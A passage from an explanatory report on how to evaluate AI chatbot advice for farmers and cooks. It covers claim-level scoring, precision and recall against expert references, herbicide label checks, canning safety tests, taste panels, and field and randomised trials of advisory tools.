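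Splitting the claims in the table further would not always help. Someone could split "spray fomesafen over the sesame by drone" into "fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds" and "a drone can spray a sesame field". Both are true, but neither contains the mistake, which was using this chemical on this crop. An atomic claim has to keep the conditions that decide whether it is true, and here those include the method of spraying. 凤凰网 reports that, according to local technicians, farmers can use fomesafen in some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but spraying the whole field would kill the crop.

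### How errors accumulate

An answer with many claims is likely to contain a mistake even when each claim is probably right. Suppose that an answer makes ten claims, that each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and that a mistake in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Two answers in five would contain at least one error. For the whole answer to be right 95 per cent of the time, each claim would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

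In practice, errors often occur together. If a chatbot mistakes the crop, the product, dose and timing may all be wrong too. If each of ten claims has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two errors ever occur in the same answer, to 95 per cent, if the errors always coincide. The average share of correct claims is 95 per cent throughout this range, so it can't be used to tell how often the whole answer is safe to follow.

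An average can also hide how serious an error is. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2026) asked ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, for a programme to keep pests out of a food factory. She marked the programme section by section and gave it 7.75 points out of 9, or 86.1 per cent. Yet the programme put bait stations inside the factory, where she allows only live traps. She called the inaccuracies in this section critical, but it lost at most half a point for them because it also contained sound advice about doors, waste and cleaning. If she had graded each claim separately, she could have marked the bait stations as harmful.

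### Precision, recall and F1

A chatbot can avoid errors by leaving most things out, so graders often count omissions as well. Precision is the share of the facts in an answer that are correct. Recall is the share of the needed facts that the answer contains. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose experts list ten facts a farmer needs in order to spray safely, and a chatbot gives two facts, both correct and on the list. Its precision is 2/2, or 100 per cent, and its recall is 2/10, or 20 per cent. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 33 per cent. An ordinary average would be 60 per cent, but F1 is closer to the lower figure.

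Suppose another chatbot gives sixteen facts, eight of which are on the list. Its precision is 50 per cent, its recall is 80 per cent and its F1 is 62 per cent, nearly twice as high. Whether the farmer is better off with this answer depends on the other eight facts, which may all be harmless or may include a harmful one, such as using fomesafen on sesame. F1 gives every fact the same weight, so harmful claims still need a separate check.

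### Reference answers for farmers in Bihar

Measuring recall requires a list of the facts that an answer should contain. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Digital Green, a non-profit whose chatbot Farmer.Chat advises small farmers, made such lists for Bihar, a state in eastern India. Digital Green grouped the questions that farmers had sent to the chatbot and prioritised the fifth of question types that made up about 70 per cent of the traffic.

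Four experts reviewed AI answers to these questions. They had worked for five to ten years as agronomists, farmer trainers or extension officers (public-service advisers to farmers). An expert scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, and marked what was wrong or missing. The expert then wrote a corrected version with local details, such as Bihar's planting dates and the pesticide products approved there. The study uses 11,966 of these corrected versions, covering 60 crops, as its reference answers.

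Two experts independently scored 20 per cent of the answers, and a senior agronomist decided the cases where their scores differed by more than one point. One expert scored each of the other 80 per cent. Previously scored answers made up a tenth of the queue, which let Digital Green notice if a reviewer's standards drifted. The experts excluded answers that recommended banned pesticides or left out required safety instructions. They recorded both organic and chemical methods where both were legitimate.

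The experts agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on quantities such as doses and application rates. They differed more about practices, such as whether to use organic or chemical methods and how to time the work to local conditions. Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences between regions and methods rather than to careless scoring. If they are right, a grader can require a single figure for a dose but should accept several practices. High agreement on doses doesn't prove the doses are correct, since experts who learned from the same manual would share its mistakes.

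Software then split the reference answers into 110,723 facts, about nine per answer. It merged facts that differed only in wording and looked for conflicts. The most serious conflicts went back to the experts.

The way the software splits an answer affects the score. One example is the advice to apply 120 kilograms of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, per hectare in two doses, at 21 and 45 days after transplanting rice. The software splits this into four facts: the total, the number of doses and the two dates. A chatbot that gives only the total scores one out of four. If the software had kept the advice as a single fact, the same chatbot would score zero out of one. Recall figures are therefore comparable only between studies that split answers in the same way.

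### Deciding whether two claims match

The software also has to decide when a chatbot's wording counts as a match. Under Digital Green's instructions, "three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting", but an answer that recommends urea after transplanting without giving a dose or date does not count as a match. The instructions are looser elsewhere, where "late autumn" matches "November".

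In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) applied a stricter rule to questions about treating crops. Their questions and reference answers come from Bangladeshi government publications. An answer counts as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match the source, although a list of 210 alternative names lets the software recognise urea in English or Bengali. One model they trained got 123 of 346 answers right after one pass through the training data and none right after a second, but its F1 for chemical names alone rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41.

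Reza and colleagues attribute the zero to strict format rules. That may be part of the reason, but a farmer needs to know whether a dose is correct, and a score for names can't distinguish a correct dose in an unusual format from a wrong one.

For general questions, Reza and colleagues calculate F1 over shared words instead of facts. The reference is a passage copied from a publication, so a short, correct answer can score badly because it uses fewer and different words. They acknowledge this problem. Their F1 figures can't be compared with Digital Green's.

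A claim that matches nothing in the source is not necessarily false. In one example from *KrishokChat*, a farmer asks what to spray on rice with blast, a fungal disease. The recommended treatment in the source is mancozeb at 2 grams per litre, but the model's answer is carbendazim at 5 grams per litre. The verdict is "hallucination", the usual term for something a model has made up, because neither the chemical nor the dose is in the source. But someone would have to read the carbendazim label to find out whether a farmer may use it on blast, and at what dose.

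Digital Green looks separately for contradictions, claims that conflict with a fact in the reference. If the reference gives 0.5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water and the chatbot gives 5 ml, the software reports a serious contradiction. It does not report one when two answers recommend different methods for the same goal, since both may work. On 200 questions about pesticides, Digital Green's own system produced about three contradictions and the ordinary models about six. Singh and colleagues recognise that these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

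Wu's plan could have passed this test. An expert who writes a reference answer about weeds in sesame will recommend suitable herbicides but may not think to rule out fomesafen. The chatbot's claim would then neither match nor contradict anything in the reference answer, and would lower precision no more than a harmless remark about the soil. Checking the claim against the herbicide's label catches the mistake, because the label lists the permitted crops and the absence of sesame is evidence against the claim.

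### Results by model

Digital Green tested ten models on 1,197 questions that it had kept out of training. It also fine-tuned (further trained) three of them to answer questions with the experts' facts. The smaller training set has about 12,000 examples from the experts, and the larger has 130,000, some of them machine-generated.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6% | 62.2% | 37.3% |
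| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1% | 58.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.2% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.7% | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 19.2% | 31.3% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 18.7% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 12,000 | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.7% |
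| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 130,000 | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 12,000 | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 130,000 | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 12,000 | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and most of the other models in 2024, so the scores don't show how well a chatbot advises farmers in late 2026. They are more useful for illustrating the measures. Like the cautious chatbot in the earlier example, Llama 3 8B left out most of what the experts thought a farmer needed, though nearly everything it gave was on their list. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 did badly partly because only about half of what they wrote was relevant to the question. Singh and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions, which was the same for every model, suited these two less well.

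Fine-tuning on the experts' examples nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall but lowered its precision by 11 points. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable because leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding something slightly inaccurate. This is reasonable if the additions are minor, but in Wu's field one added herbicide killed the crop, while the omissions hardly mattered.

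More training data did not always help. GPT-4o Mini's F1 was 45.5 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixed set of 42,000 examples, but 33.0 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixed set of 62,000, lower than its score without fine-tuning.

Scores also varied with the subject of the question. The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini reached an average F1 of 61.1 per cent on irrigation, where recommendations are fairly standard, and 44.6 per cent on when to harvest, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market. For vegetable harvests it scored 22.7 per cent. These averages come from 211 questions across 19 combinations of crop and topic, so each combination's figure is based on very few answers.

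### The same answers against Wikipedia

Singh and colleagues also scored GPT-4o Mini with FActScore, an earlier method that splits an answer into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia. Fine-tuning had raised the model's F1 against the experts' facts from 37.2 to 51.8 per cent, but it lowered the FActScore result from 0.72 to 0.68. RAGAS, which compares an answer with documents that software has retrieved, also favoured the original model, by 0.81 to 0.76. A developer with only Wikipedia to check against would therefore keep the original model, even though it did worse against the experts' facts.

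One explanation is that Wikipedia has little specialised farming knowledge, so checking against it doesn't detect better advice for Bihar. Singh and colleagues also consider that the fine-tuned model may make more claims that general sources can't confirm.

Their table suggests that the choice of reference also affected the result by limiting what the researchers could measure. FActScore measures only precision, and the fine-tuned model's precision fell against the experts' facts as well as against Wikipedia, from 64.3 to 53.3 per cent on the experts' facts. The fine-tuned model did better on recall, which nobody can calculate from Wikipedia because an encyclopaedia doesn't contain a list of what a farmer in Bihar needs to know.

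For those farmers, the experts' list is the more useful reference, but it has its own bias. The fine-tuned model had trained on other answers by the same four experts, so its score partly measures how well it learned their way of giving advice. In a separate comparison, four agronomists read answers from both versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned model on 203 of 308 questions. They could not declare a tie, and only one of them judged each question. Singh and colleagues want field trials next, to find out whether better scores lead to better yields or smaller crop losses.

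### Reading herbicide labels

Pesticide labels come closer to the fixed rules of a formal check than any other written source a farmer can consult. In the United States, farmers break the law if they use a product in a way that conflicts with its label. Labels are still difficult for chatbots, however.

GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, an article from a US network of weed researchers, describes a test by four weed scientists who advise farmers. They put 24 realistic questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a chatbot that draws on the publications of university advisory services. Some questions were simple, some had several steps and a few contained spelling mistakes. The article is undated, but Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation* dates it to March 2026. The foundation has no obvious reason to get the date wrong, but it makes ExtensionBot and advertises the bot's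 80 per cent score on herbicide resistance while leaving out its overall score of 54 per cent.

The scientists gave each answer 3 points for excellent, 2 for good, 1 for fair and 0 for poor. ChatGPT came first with 60 per cent of the possible points, an average of 1.8 per answer, which is a little below "good". The others scored between 51 and 56 per cent. These percentages are shares of the possible points, not of correct answers. On herbicide labels, the three general chatbots scored between 19 and 33 per cent, at best an average of "fair", and ExtensionBot scored 43 per cent.

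Most of the problems with labels were omissions. The scientists asked whether farmers can use the herbicide clethodim against grasses in alfalfa, a fodder crop. All four chatbots correctly answered yes, but none covered the important qualifications: some grasses survive clethodim, some other products weaken it when mixed in the same tank, and the farmer should read the label. These answers had high precision and low recall. DeepSeek also added an irrelevant passage about alfalfa plants poisoning their own seedlings.

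Other answers contained claims that were wrong or impossible to trace. DeepSeek said metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed. The two herbicides attack weeds in the same way, so pigweed that resists one may also resist the other, depending on how the resistance works. Gemini claimed without a source that resistance causes only one in ten herbicide failures, and the scientist who had asked wondered where the number came from. Only ExtensionBot consistently linked to its sources.

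GROW's scores reflect only the answers given during its test, and the chatbots often gave a different answer when a scientist repeated a question. Extension Foundation cites researchers who asked three OpenAI models the same question about grazing cattle 1,000 times each. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent depending on the model. Vegetable Growers News (2026) reported that Penn State researchers also found wide differences when they tested several chatbots on growing cucumbers in greenhouses. A farmer therefore has to check the particular answer he gets, whatever the chatbot scored in somebody else's test.

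Manufacturers also revise their labels, and the old versions stay online, where a chatbot can find one and quote it accurately. Michael Flessner, one of the four scientists, thinks this probably contributed to the errors, and points out that only the label on the jug matters. Two neighbours with jugs from different years could therefore have different correct answers, so a grader needs to know the exact product and label version as well as the text. Expert references can go out of date too. Singh and colleagues expect pesticide approvals and weed or pest resistance to change every one to three years, and their system doesn't yet track how old a fact is.

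A grader that has the right label must also keep the label's conditions. Adjesiwor (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replace the Human Touch in Agricultural Extension?*, asked four now-outdated chatbots how long a farmer should wait after spraying the herbicide Zidua before sowing grass for seed. Three gave wrong answers, between two weeks and four months. The fourth, a chatbot built for farmers, correctly answered 11 months if the field had received more than 15 inches of rain or irrigation since spraying, and 18 months if it had received less. If the reference answer were only "wait 11 months", a grader using it would accept advice that was seven months too short for a dry field.

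Some errors can be found without checking a herbicide's label. Adjesiwor also asked about wild oats that had become resistant to ACCase inhibitors, a group of herbicides, and Microsoft's Copilot recommended three herbicides from that group.

Giving a model the correct text improves its answers but does not make them reliable. Reza and colleagues gave six models the exact passage that contained the answer. The best model got the chemical, dose and unit right in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent without the passage. All six still gave chemicals or doses that were not in the source in 4 to 7 per cent of their answers. A link to the right document is therefore not enough reason to trust an answer without opening the document and comparing the two.

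### References that nobody has fully checked

When an answer disagrees with a reference, the error may be in the reference. *KrishokChat* includes 1,000 questions from real farmers, with 300 from field interviews, 483 from Facebook groups and 217 from a question-and-answer site. For each question, software narrowed a collection of 2,946 passages, typically to between 5 and 15. One researcher with a background in agriculture then read these and chose the passage that became the ground truth.

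An extension officer checked 69 of the interview questions and agreed with the chosen answer every time. Nobody made a second check of the 700 questions from the internet. Reza and colleagues acknowledge this and do not describe the answers as uniformly expert-verified. The officer's agreement is encouraging, but even if the 69 questions were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of about 4 per cent. It is even weaker evidence about the Facebook questions, because they come from a different source.

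Each answer cites an official publication, which can make it look more certain than it is. A reader can use the citation to find the passage, but somebody still has to judge whether the passage fits the question. Farmers often describe a symptom, such as yellow leaves, that occurs in many crops. A passage about yellow leaves in rice may be genuine and correct but still be the wrong answer for a farmer who grows maize. Software that searches for similar wording tends to confuse such cases, so Reza and colleagues had a person make the final choice.

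Wu had even less information to check. The company behind his chatbot told reporters that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. The company said it would look for the page behind the fomesafen advice. Until someone finds that page, nobody can tell whether the mistake came from the page or from the chatbot.

The officer in Bangladesh compared answers with publications but did not test whether the treatments worked on the farms. The canning tables for tomatoes have stronger support because they are based on laboratory tests.

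## Testing an answer in the kitchen or the field

In November 2025, food writers complained that AI-generated summaries were spoiling their recipes. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* cites a Christmas cake by Eb Gargano, who runs the website Easy Peasy Foodie. In an AI-assembled version, a 6-inch cake bakes for three to four hours at 160°C. Gargano's recipe gives an hour and a half at that temperature, according to Gizmodo's *A New Way to Ruin Thanksgiving*.

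A cook can refute the longer time with an outcome test, by baking the cake once and finding it dry or burnt. An experienced cook will probably reject the instruction without testing it, because she has baked enough small cakes to know roughly how long they take.

Baking one cake is enough to reveal an error this large. Ovens run hot or cold and tins differ, but not enough to make up for baking a small cake for twice the proper time. To find out whether 90 minutes is better than 95, the cook would have to bake many cakes for each time, because the same differences could easily obscure which was better.

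A good result also proves less than a bad one. If the 90-minute cake comes out well, the recipe works in that oven with that tin, but the cake may still burn in another oven. The cook also has to follow the recipe exactly, because if she cuts the sugar and the cake fails, she can't tell whether the recipe or her change was to blame.

### Comparing recipes on paper

The Christmas cake example doesn't indicate how often AI recipes fail. It comes from a Bloomberg report based on conversations with 22 independent food creators, according to Futurism's *Slippery Slop*. These creators lose visitors when readers read only the summary, so they had a strong reason to pick bad examples.

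In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) compared 20 recipes written by Mixtral, an older language model, with 18 web recipes for each dish. Seven students spent 148 hours looking for each of Mixtral's ingredients and steps in the web recipes. All but eight of the 247 ingredients appeared under the same name in at least one web recipe, and a more specific search found recipes with the other eight, such as yellow pepper in paella.

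This is evidence that Mixtral recombines existing recipes, but not that the results are good. Kvapil and Fajčík removed much of the nonsense before the students started. They had Mixtral write five versions of each recipe and kept the best one, judging first by the number of plainly faulty instructions. In one failure, a recipe for tzatziki, a yoghurt and cucumber sauce, kept adding chopped vegetables, including beetroot, sweet potato and broccoli, until it reached its length limit. Kvapil and Fajčík plan to detect nonsense automatically in later work.

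The Christmas cake could have passed their comparison. For each step, the students recorded the action, the tool and the ingredients, but not the time or quantities. "Bake the cake in the oven" appears in any cake recipe, so a four-hour bake would have matched.

Some verdicts reached without a physical test also need to be tested. Kvapil and Fajčík count drying grated cucumber with a paper towel as an error because the towel would fall apart. A cook could check this in a minute by trying it.

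### Canned tomatoes

Tasting is an unsafe way to test a canning recipe. Ohio State University's *Safe at home* warns that home-canned food can look and taste delicious and still contain botulinum toxin, and that even a tiny amount of the toxin can kill.

Eating one jar without falling ill proves almost nothing about whether the process is safe, because the jar may have contained no bacteria, and then even a useless process would seem to work. A family that has eaten 1,000 jars without trouble can rule out only a rate above about 3 toxic jars in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of 1,000 safe jars is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. People would have to eat about three million jars without illness to show in the same way that fewer than one in a million is toxic.

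According to *Home Canning Safety*, a set of notices from the US National Center for Home Food Preservation, which publishes tested recipes, nobody can set a processing time for home-canned food without a heat-penetration study. Laboratory technicians place a temperature probe in the part of the jar that warms most slowly and record the temperature throughout the process. They repeat this with several jars because jars packed with the same recipe don't all heat at the same speed.

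The next step is to convert the temperatures into an amount of killing. Food engineers use the sum

F = Σ 10^((T − T₀)/z) · Δt,

where T is the temperature during a short interval Δt, T₀ is a reference temperature and z is the number of degrees that makes killing ten times faster. For botulinum spores, T₀ is about 121°C and z is about 10°C. A minute at 111°C therefore counts as a tenth of a minute at 121°C. A common minimum for low-acid food is the equivalent of three minutes at 121°C. In boiling water at 100°C, this would take more than six hours, which is why low-acid food needs a pressure canner.

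Tomatoes with enough added acid can be canned in boiling water because the acid stops surviving spores from growing, so the heat only has to kill less resistant microbes. Two recipes with the same pH can still need different times, because thick sauces and large pieces heat more slowly.

A change that seems harmless can therefore invalidate the test. Suppose a chatbot tells a cook to use frozen tomatoes in a canning recipe for fresh ones and keep the time unchanged. The National Center for Home Food Preservation warns that thawed tomatoes collapse, which makes it easy to pack too many into a jar. Heat may then not reach the middle, where harmful bacteria can survive. The centre recommends using thawed tomatoes only in a tested tomato or spaghetti sauce recipe, heating them before filling the jars and keeping all the liquid.

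Lemon juice is another example. Shops now sell bottled juice labelled "not from concentrate", but the federal standard sets a minimum acidity only for juice made from concentrate. Juice not from concentrate may be just as acidic, but the cook can't be sure. An answer key that requires only "bottled lemon juice", which was once specific enough, would now allow a product that the centre tells people not to use. The centre can't approve the new juice without testing it, and testing a different acid in a recipe takes months to years.

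A home pH meter can't replace this work. The centre says that meters costing $10 to $150 can be badly wrong, and that a proper measurement includes both the solid pieces and the liquid. Even with a perfect reading, a cook wouldn't know the processing time.

A scoring guide can require graders to compare an AI canning recipe with a laboratory-tested one. If the two differ in acid, jar size or thickness, the laboratory's result does not apply to the AI recipe.

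### Whether anyone can taste the difference

People can safely test a change to a cake recipe by eating the result. Suppose a chatbot suggests replacing the butter in a Christmas cake with oil, and a bakery wants to know whether customers will notice. The bakery can run a triangle test, in which each taster gets three coded slices, two from one version and one from the other, and has to pick the odd one out. With 24 tasters, the bakery can serve each of the six possible orders four times, so the position of a slice doesn't favour either cake.

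A taster who can't tell the cakes apart has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Out of 24 such tasters, eight will be right on average. The chance of at least k correct picks is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(24, i) · (1/3)ⁱ · (2/3)²⁴⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 24.

C(24, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tasters are right. This gives a 6.8 per cent chance of 12 or more correct picks and a 2.8 per cent chance of 13 or more. If the bakery accepts a 5 per cent risk of mistaking luck for a difference, it needs at least 13 correct picks.

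Thirteen correct picks are good evidence that some people can taste the difference. They don't show which cake is better, because a taster can pick out the odd slice whether it is drier or moister than the others. The bakery has to test preference separately, by asking each taster to choose between the two cakes. Tasters who were guessing would choose each cake half the time, so at least 18 of the 24 would have to prefer the same cake to reach the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test.

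With fewer than 13 correct picks, the bakery still can't conclude that the cakes taste the same. If a third of the tasters can tell them apart and the rest guess, the expected share of correct picks is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. A panel of 24 would then make at least 13 correct picks only about 64 per cent of the time. The other 36 per cent of the time, the bakery would miss a difference that a third of its customers can taste.

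### Plots in a field

Farmers face the same problem, but their results vary more and take longer to arrive. Suppose a chatbot recommends a new nitrogen rate, and a farmer tries it on the eastern half of a field while using his usual rate on the western half. The eastern half yields 8 per cent more. The difference may come from the new rate, or from deeper soil in the eastern half.

Agronomists deal with this by dividing the field into many small plots. They usually group neighbouring plots into blocks and assign the treatments at random within each block. Randomisation prevents the farmer from giving the new rate the best soil, on purpose or by accident. They have to use several plots per treatment because even plots with the same treatment differ, and the farmer must know by how much before he can judge an 8 per cent gain.

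The number of plots depends on the size of the gain relative to this ordinary variation. Let v be the standard deviation between plots with the same treatment and d the true gain, both as percentages of the average yield. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, which means that the trial would detect the gain four times out of five, each treatment needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v/d)²

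plots. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If plots vary by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent gain requires about 16 plots per treatment and a 5 per cent gain about 63. Halving the gain quadruples the work, so small improvements, which may be worth a lot of money over a whole farm, are expensive to confirm.

Large effects are much easier to detect. Wu, the Chinese farmer whose sesame died after he followed a chatbot's herbicide advice, saw the damage within a day. If he had sprayed one narrow strip and waited until the next afternoon, he would have lost only a few rows and could have compared them with his untreated sesame. The test wouldn't have shown which of the four chemicals was responsible, but it would have given him enough reason not to spray the rest of the field.

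### A trial of AI fertiliser advice

*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on winter wheat in England. A machine-learning model sets the season's total nitrogen when the farmer sows. In spring the farmer reports problems, such as soil too wet for a tractor, and the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposes new dates and doses without exceeding the total. An agronomist reviews each proposal, and during the pilot season caught one in which Gemini had treated wheat meant for bread flour as animal feed.

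From 2024 to 2026, the recommendations used 21 per cent less nitrogen on average than the agronomists' standard practice. Wang and colleagues found no significant loss of yield in any of seven comparisons, but each comparison had only four or six plots per treatment. If yields vary by 10 per cent between plots, the formula above implies that a comparison with four plots per treatment can reliably detect only differences of about 20 per cent or more, and one with six plots only differences of about 16 per cent or more.

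In the comparison at one commercial site in 2025–26, the plots with AI advice yielded 6.72 tonnes per hectare and the others 6.90, with a p-value of 0.68. The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 1.1 tonnes less with AI advice to 0.7 tonnes more, so the data are compatible with a loss of about 15 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide and that they didn't test whether the yields were equivalent. To test this, a farmer would first have to choose the largest loss he could tolerate, perhaps 3 per cent, and then collect enough data to rule out anything worse.

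A different part of the experiment gives better support for using less nitrogen. At another commercial site in 2024–25, Wang and colleagues applied seven nitrogen rates between 0 and 300 kilograms per hectare. Yields did not rise noticeably above about 150. The AI system had recommended 197 and the standard programme used 320, so at least some of the extra fertiliser was probably wasted. Testing a series of rates like this comes close to establishing a ground truth for one field in one year.

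The trials needed to measure protein as well as grain yield, because millers typically want 13 per cent protein in wheat for bread and a farmer who misses this may get a lower price. In 2024–25, protein was lower with the AI recommendation at all five sites, significantly so at four. In one trial it fell from 12.12 to 10.15 per cent.

In 2025–26, when the language model was adjusting the doses, the trials found no significant difference in protein. This isn't good evidence that the model solved the problem, because the fields and weather were also different and the cut in nitrogen was smaller. A fair comparison would have needed plots that received the original, unadjusted recommendation, and there were none that year.

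### Other farms and other years

Testing more plots in one field gives a better estimate of the right nitrogen rate for that field in that year, but the right rate in a neighbouring field may be quite different. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of six commercial wheat fields in England, where the most profitable rate ranged from 10 to 322 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The UK's official nutrient guide recommended between 190 and 210 for all six.

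It is often better to spread the same plots over several farms. Suppose the true gain from some piece of advice varies between farms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and plots vary by 10 per cent as before. With s farms and n plots per treatment on each, the standard error of the estimated average gain is

√(10²/s + 2 × 10²/(s × n)).

Sixty plots per treatment on one farm give a standard error of about 10 points. Spreading the same sixty plots across six farms, ten on each, reduces it to about 4.5. Adding plots to the single farm would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how typical that farm is.

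Differences between years cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues tested their nitrogen model against yields from 53 seasons at Broadbalk, a long-running wheat experiment at Rothamsted, an English research station. For each season, they calculated how much grain a farmer would have lost by using the model's nitrogen rate instead of the best possible one. Before they added a correction, the typical loss was only 0.13 tonnes per hectare, but in 2002 and 2022 it was between 2 and 3 tonnes. A trial in three randomly chosen seasons would miss both of those years about nine times in ten. The correction reduced the typical loss, though not by a statistically significant amount, and losses in the most extreme seasons remained large.

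Simulations can test farming advice over more years without the wait for each harvest. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) evaluates AI advice for maize in two parts of South Asia, one irrigated and one rain-fed. The researchers ran a crop simulator with recorded weather from 11 growing seasons and compared the results with those of the standard regional recommendations. They could repeat a season with the same weather and change only the advice, which a farmer can't do. But if the simulator misrepresents how maize responds to nitrogen in wet years, all its comparisons for those years may be wrong, so field trials are still needed to check it.

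### Do farmers who use AI advice grow more?

People often report other measures of success, such as how many farmers use a service or how much they like it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI services in Kenya and Bihar, including Digital Green's chatbot. The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used them. The average net promoter score was 60, compared with 46 for digital farming services worldwide. To calculate this score, researchers ask people how likely they are to recommend a service, on a scale from 0 to 10, then subtract the percentage who answer 6 or less from the percentage who answer 9 or 10.

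The farmers evidently liked the services, but the survey didn't establish whether the advice improved their harvests. A third said the information was not easy to understand. The respondents were unusually well educated for small farmers, with 30 per cent holding a degree or similar qualification. Collis and colleagues describe rigorous evaluations of yields and livelihoods as the next step.

A farmer can also be satisfied with a chatbot just before making an expensive mistake. IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* reports that Wu had followed his chatbot's advice on fertiliser and routine pest control for nearly a year with good results, so he might well have recommended it to his neighbours the day before he sprayed his sesame.

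A higher yield does not by itself show that an AI tool's advice worked. iAfrica reports that Henry Gichobi, a rice farmer in Kenya, went from 63 to 113 bags per hectare in the three years after he started using an AI tool that recommends fertiliser. The tool may have helped, but he had no comparison plot, so the increase could also reflect better weather, better seed or more money to spend on fertiliser. CGIAR's *Raising productivity and profits* claims a 60 per cent increase in yields and profits for rice farmers in Rwanda who used AgWise. CGIAR, an international agricultural research network, has an obvious interest in reporting good results for AgWise because it is CGIAR's own tool.

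Farmers who choose to install an advice app may already be more skilled or better off than those who don't, which can distort a comparison of their harvests. *Adoption impact and heterogeneity of mobile agricultural advisory technologies among smallholder farmers* (2025) tries to correct for this by matching users of the app RiceAdvice with similar non-users in a sample of 795 rice farmers in Nigeria. The users harvested 1,907 kilograms more per hectare. Matching accounts only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, so if users were also more diligent, some of that difference would be due to diligence.

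Random assignment also accounts for differences in diligence, because chance puts diligent farmers in both groups. *One Size Fits All?*, a randomised trial of an app that gives Nigerian rice farmers personal fertiliser advice, found that the app raised yields by 7 per cent and profits by 10 per cent without increasing overall fertiliser use. The two Nigerian studies differ in more than their methods, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the bias, but the 7 per cent figure is more trustworthy because it comes from a randomised trial.

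*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India, though it tested a digital advisory service rather than a chatbot. The service raised yields modestly on average, and the benefit was concentrated where the weather was bad. In areas hit by certain weather shocks, harvests were up to 9 per cent larger and severe crop losses up to 21 per cent less common, so a trial in a mild year might have found almost nothing. Cole and colleagues also estimated yields from satellite images, in case farmers who had received the advice exaggerated their harvests, and these estimates supported the main results.

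*Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion article in Devex, counts more than 15 randomised trials of digital advice in eight countries. It reports that such services improve yields overall, but that many early ones had limited effects. A developer therefore can't assume that its chatbot works just because other services did.

Randomised trials of chatbots are under way. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of Digital Green's chatbot with about 3,000 participants in 600 Kenyan villages. It covers two growing seasons and runs until March 2027. Half the villages get help installing the chatbot. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, knowledge, practices and ability to make decisions, while productivity and income are secondary. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale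 Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a similar trial in 317 villages. In Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 villages and measures yields and profit margins, but every farmer in the trial can use the AI tool, so the trial can only compare different kinds of advice.

These trials assign whole villages because farmers talk to each other. Collis and colleagues heard in interviews that users often passed the advice on. If half the farmers in a village had the chatbot, the other half would soon hear its suggestions, and the difference between the two groups would shrink even if the advice was excellent. But people in one village share soil and rain, so five farmers from the same village provide less information than five from different villages. If the correlation between neighbours' yields is 0.1, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (5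 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4. The 3,000 participants in Kenya would then provide as much information as about 2,100 independent ones.

Even a clear result would be about the service as a whole. Good advice can fail to raise yields because farmers can't act on it. In the survey that Collis and colleagues report, half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the supplies. An average can also hide bad advice. If a chatbot's advice helped 999 farmers harvest 7 per cent more but destroyed one farmer's crop, the trial would still show a gain of almost 7 per cent. That would be a good reason to offer farmers the chatbot, but a farmer whose chatbot suggests an unfamiliar herbicide would still have to read the label and try it on a strip first.

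## Choosing experts and measuring how reliable they are

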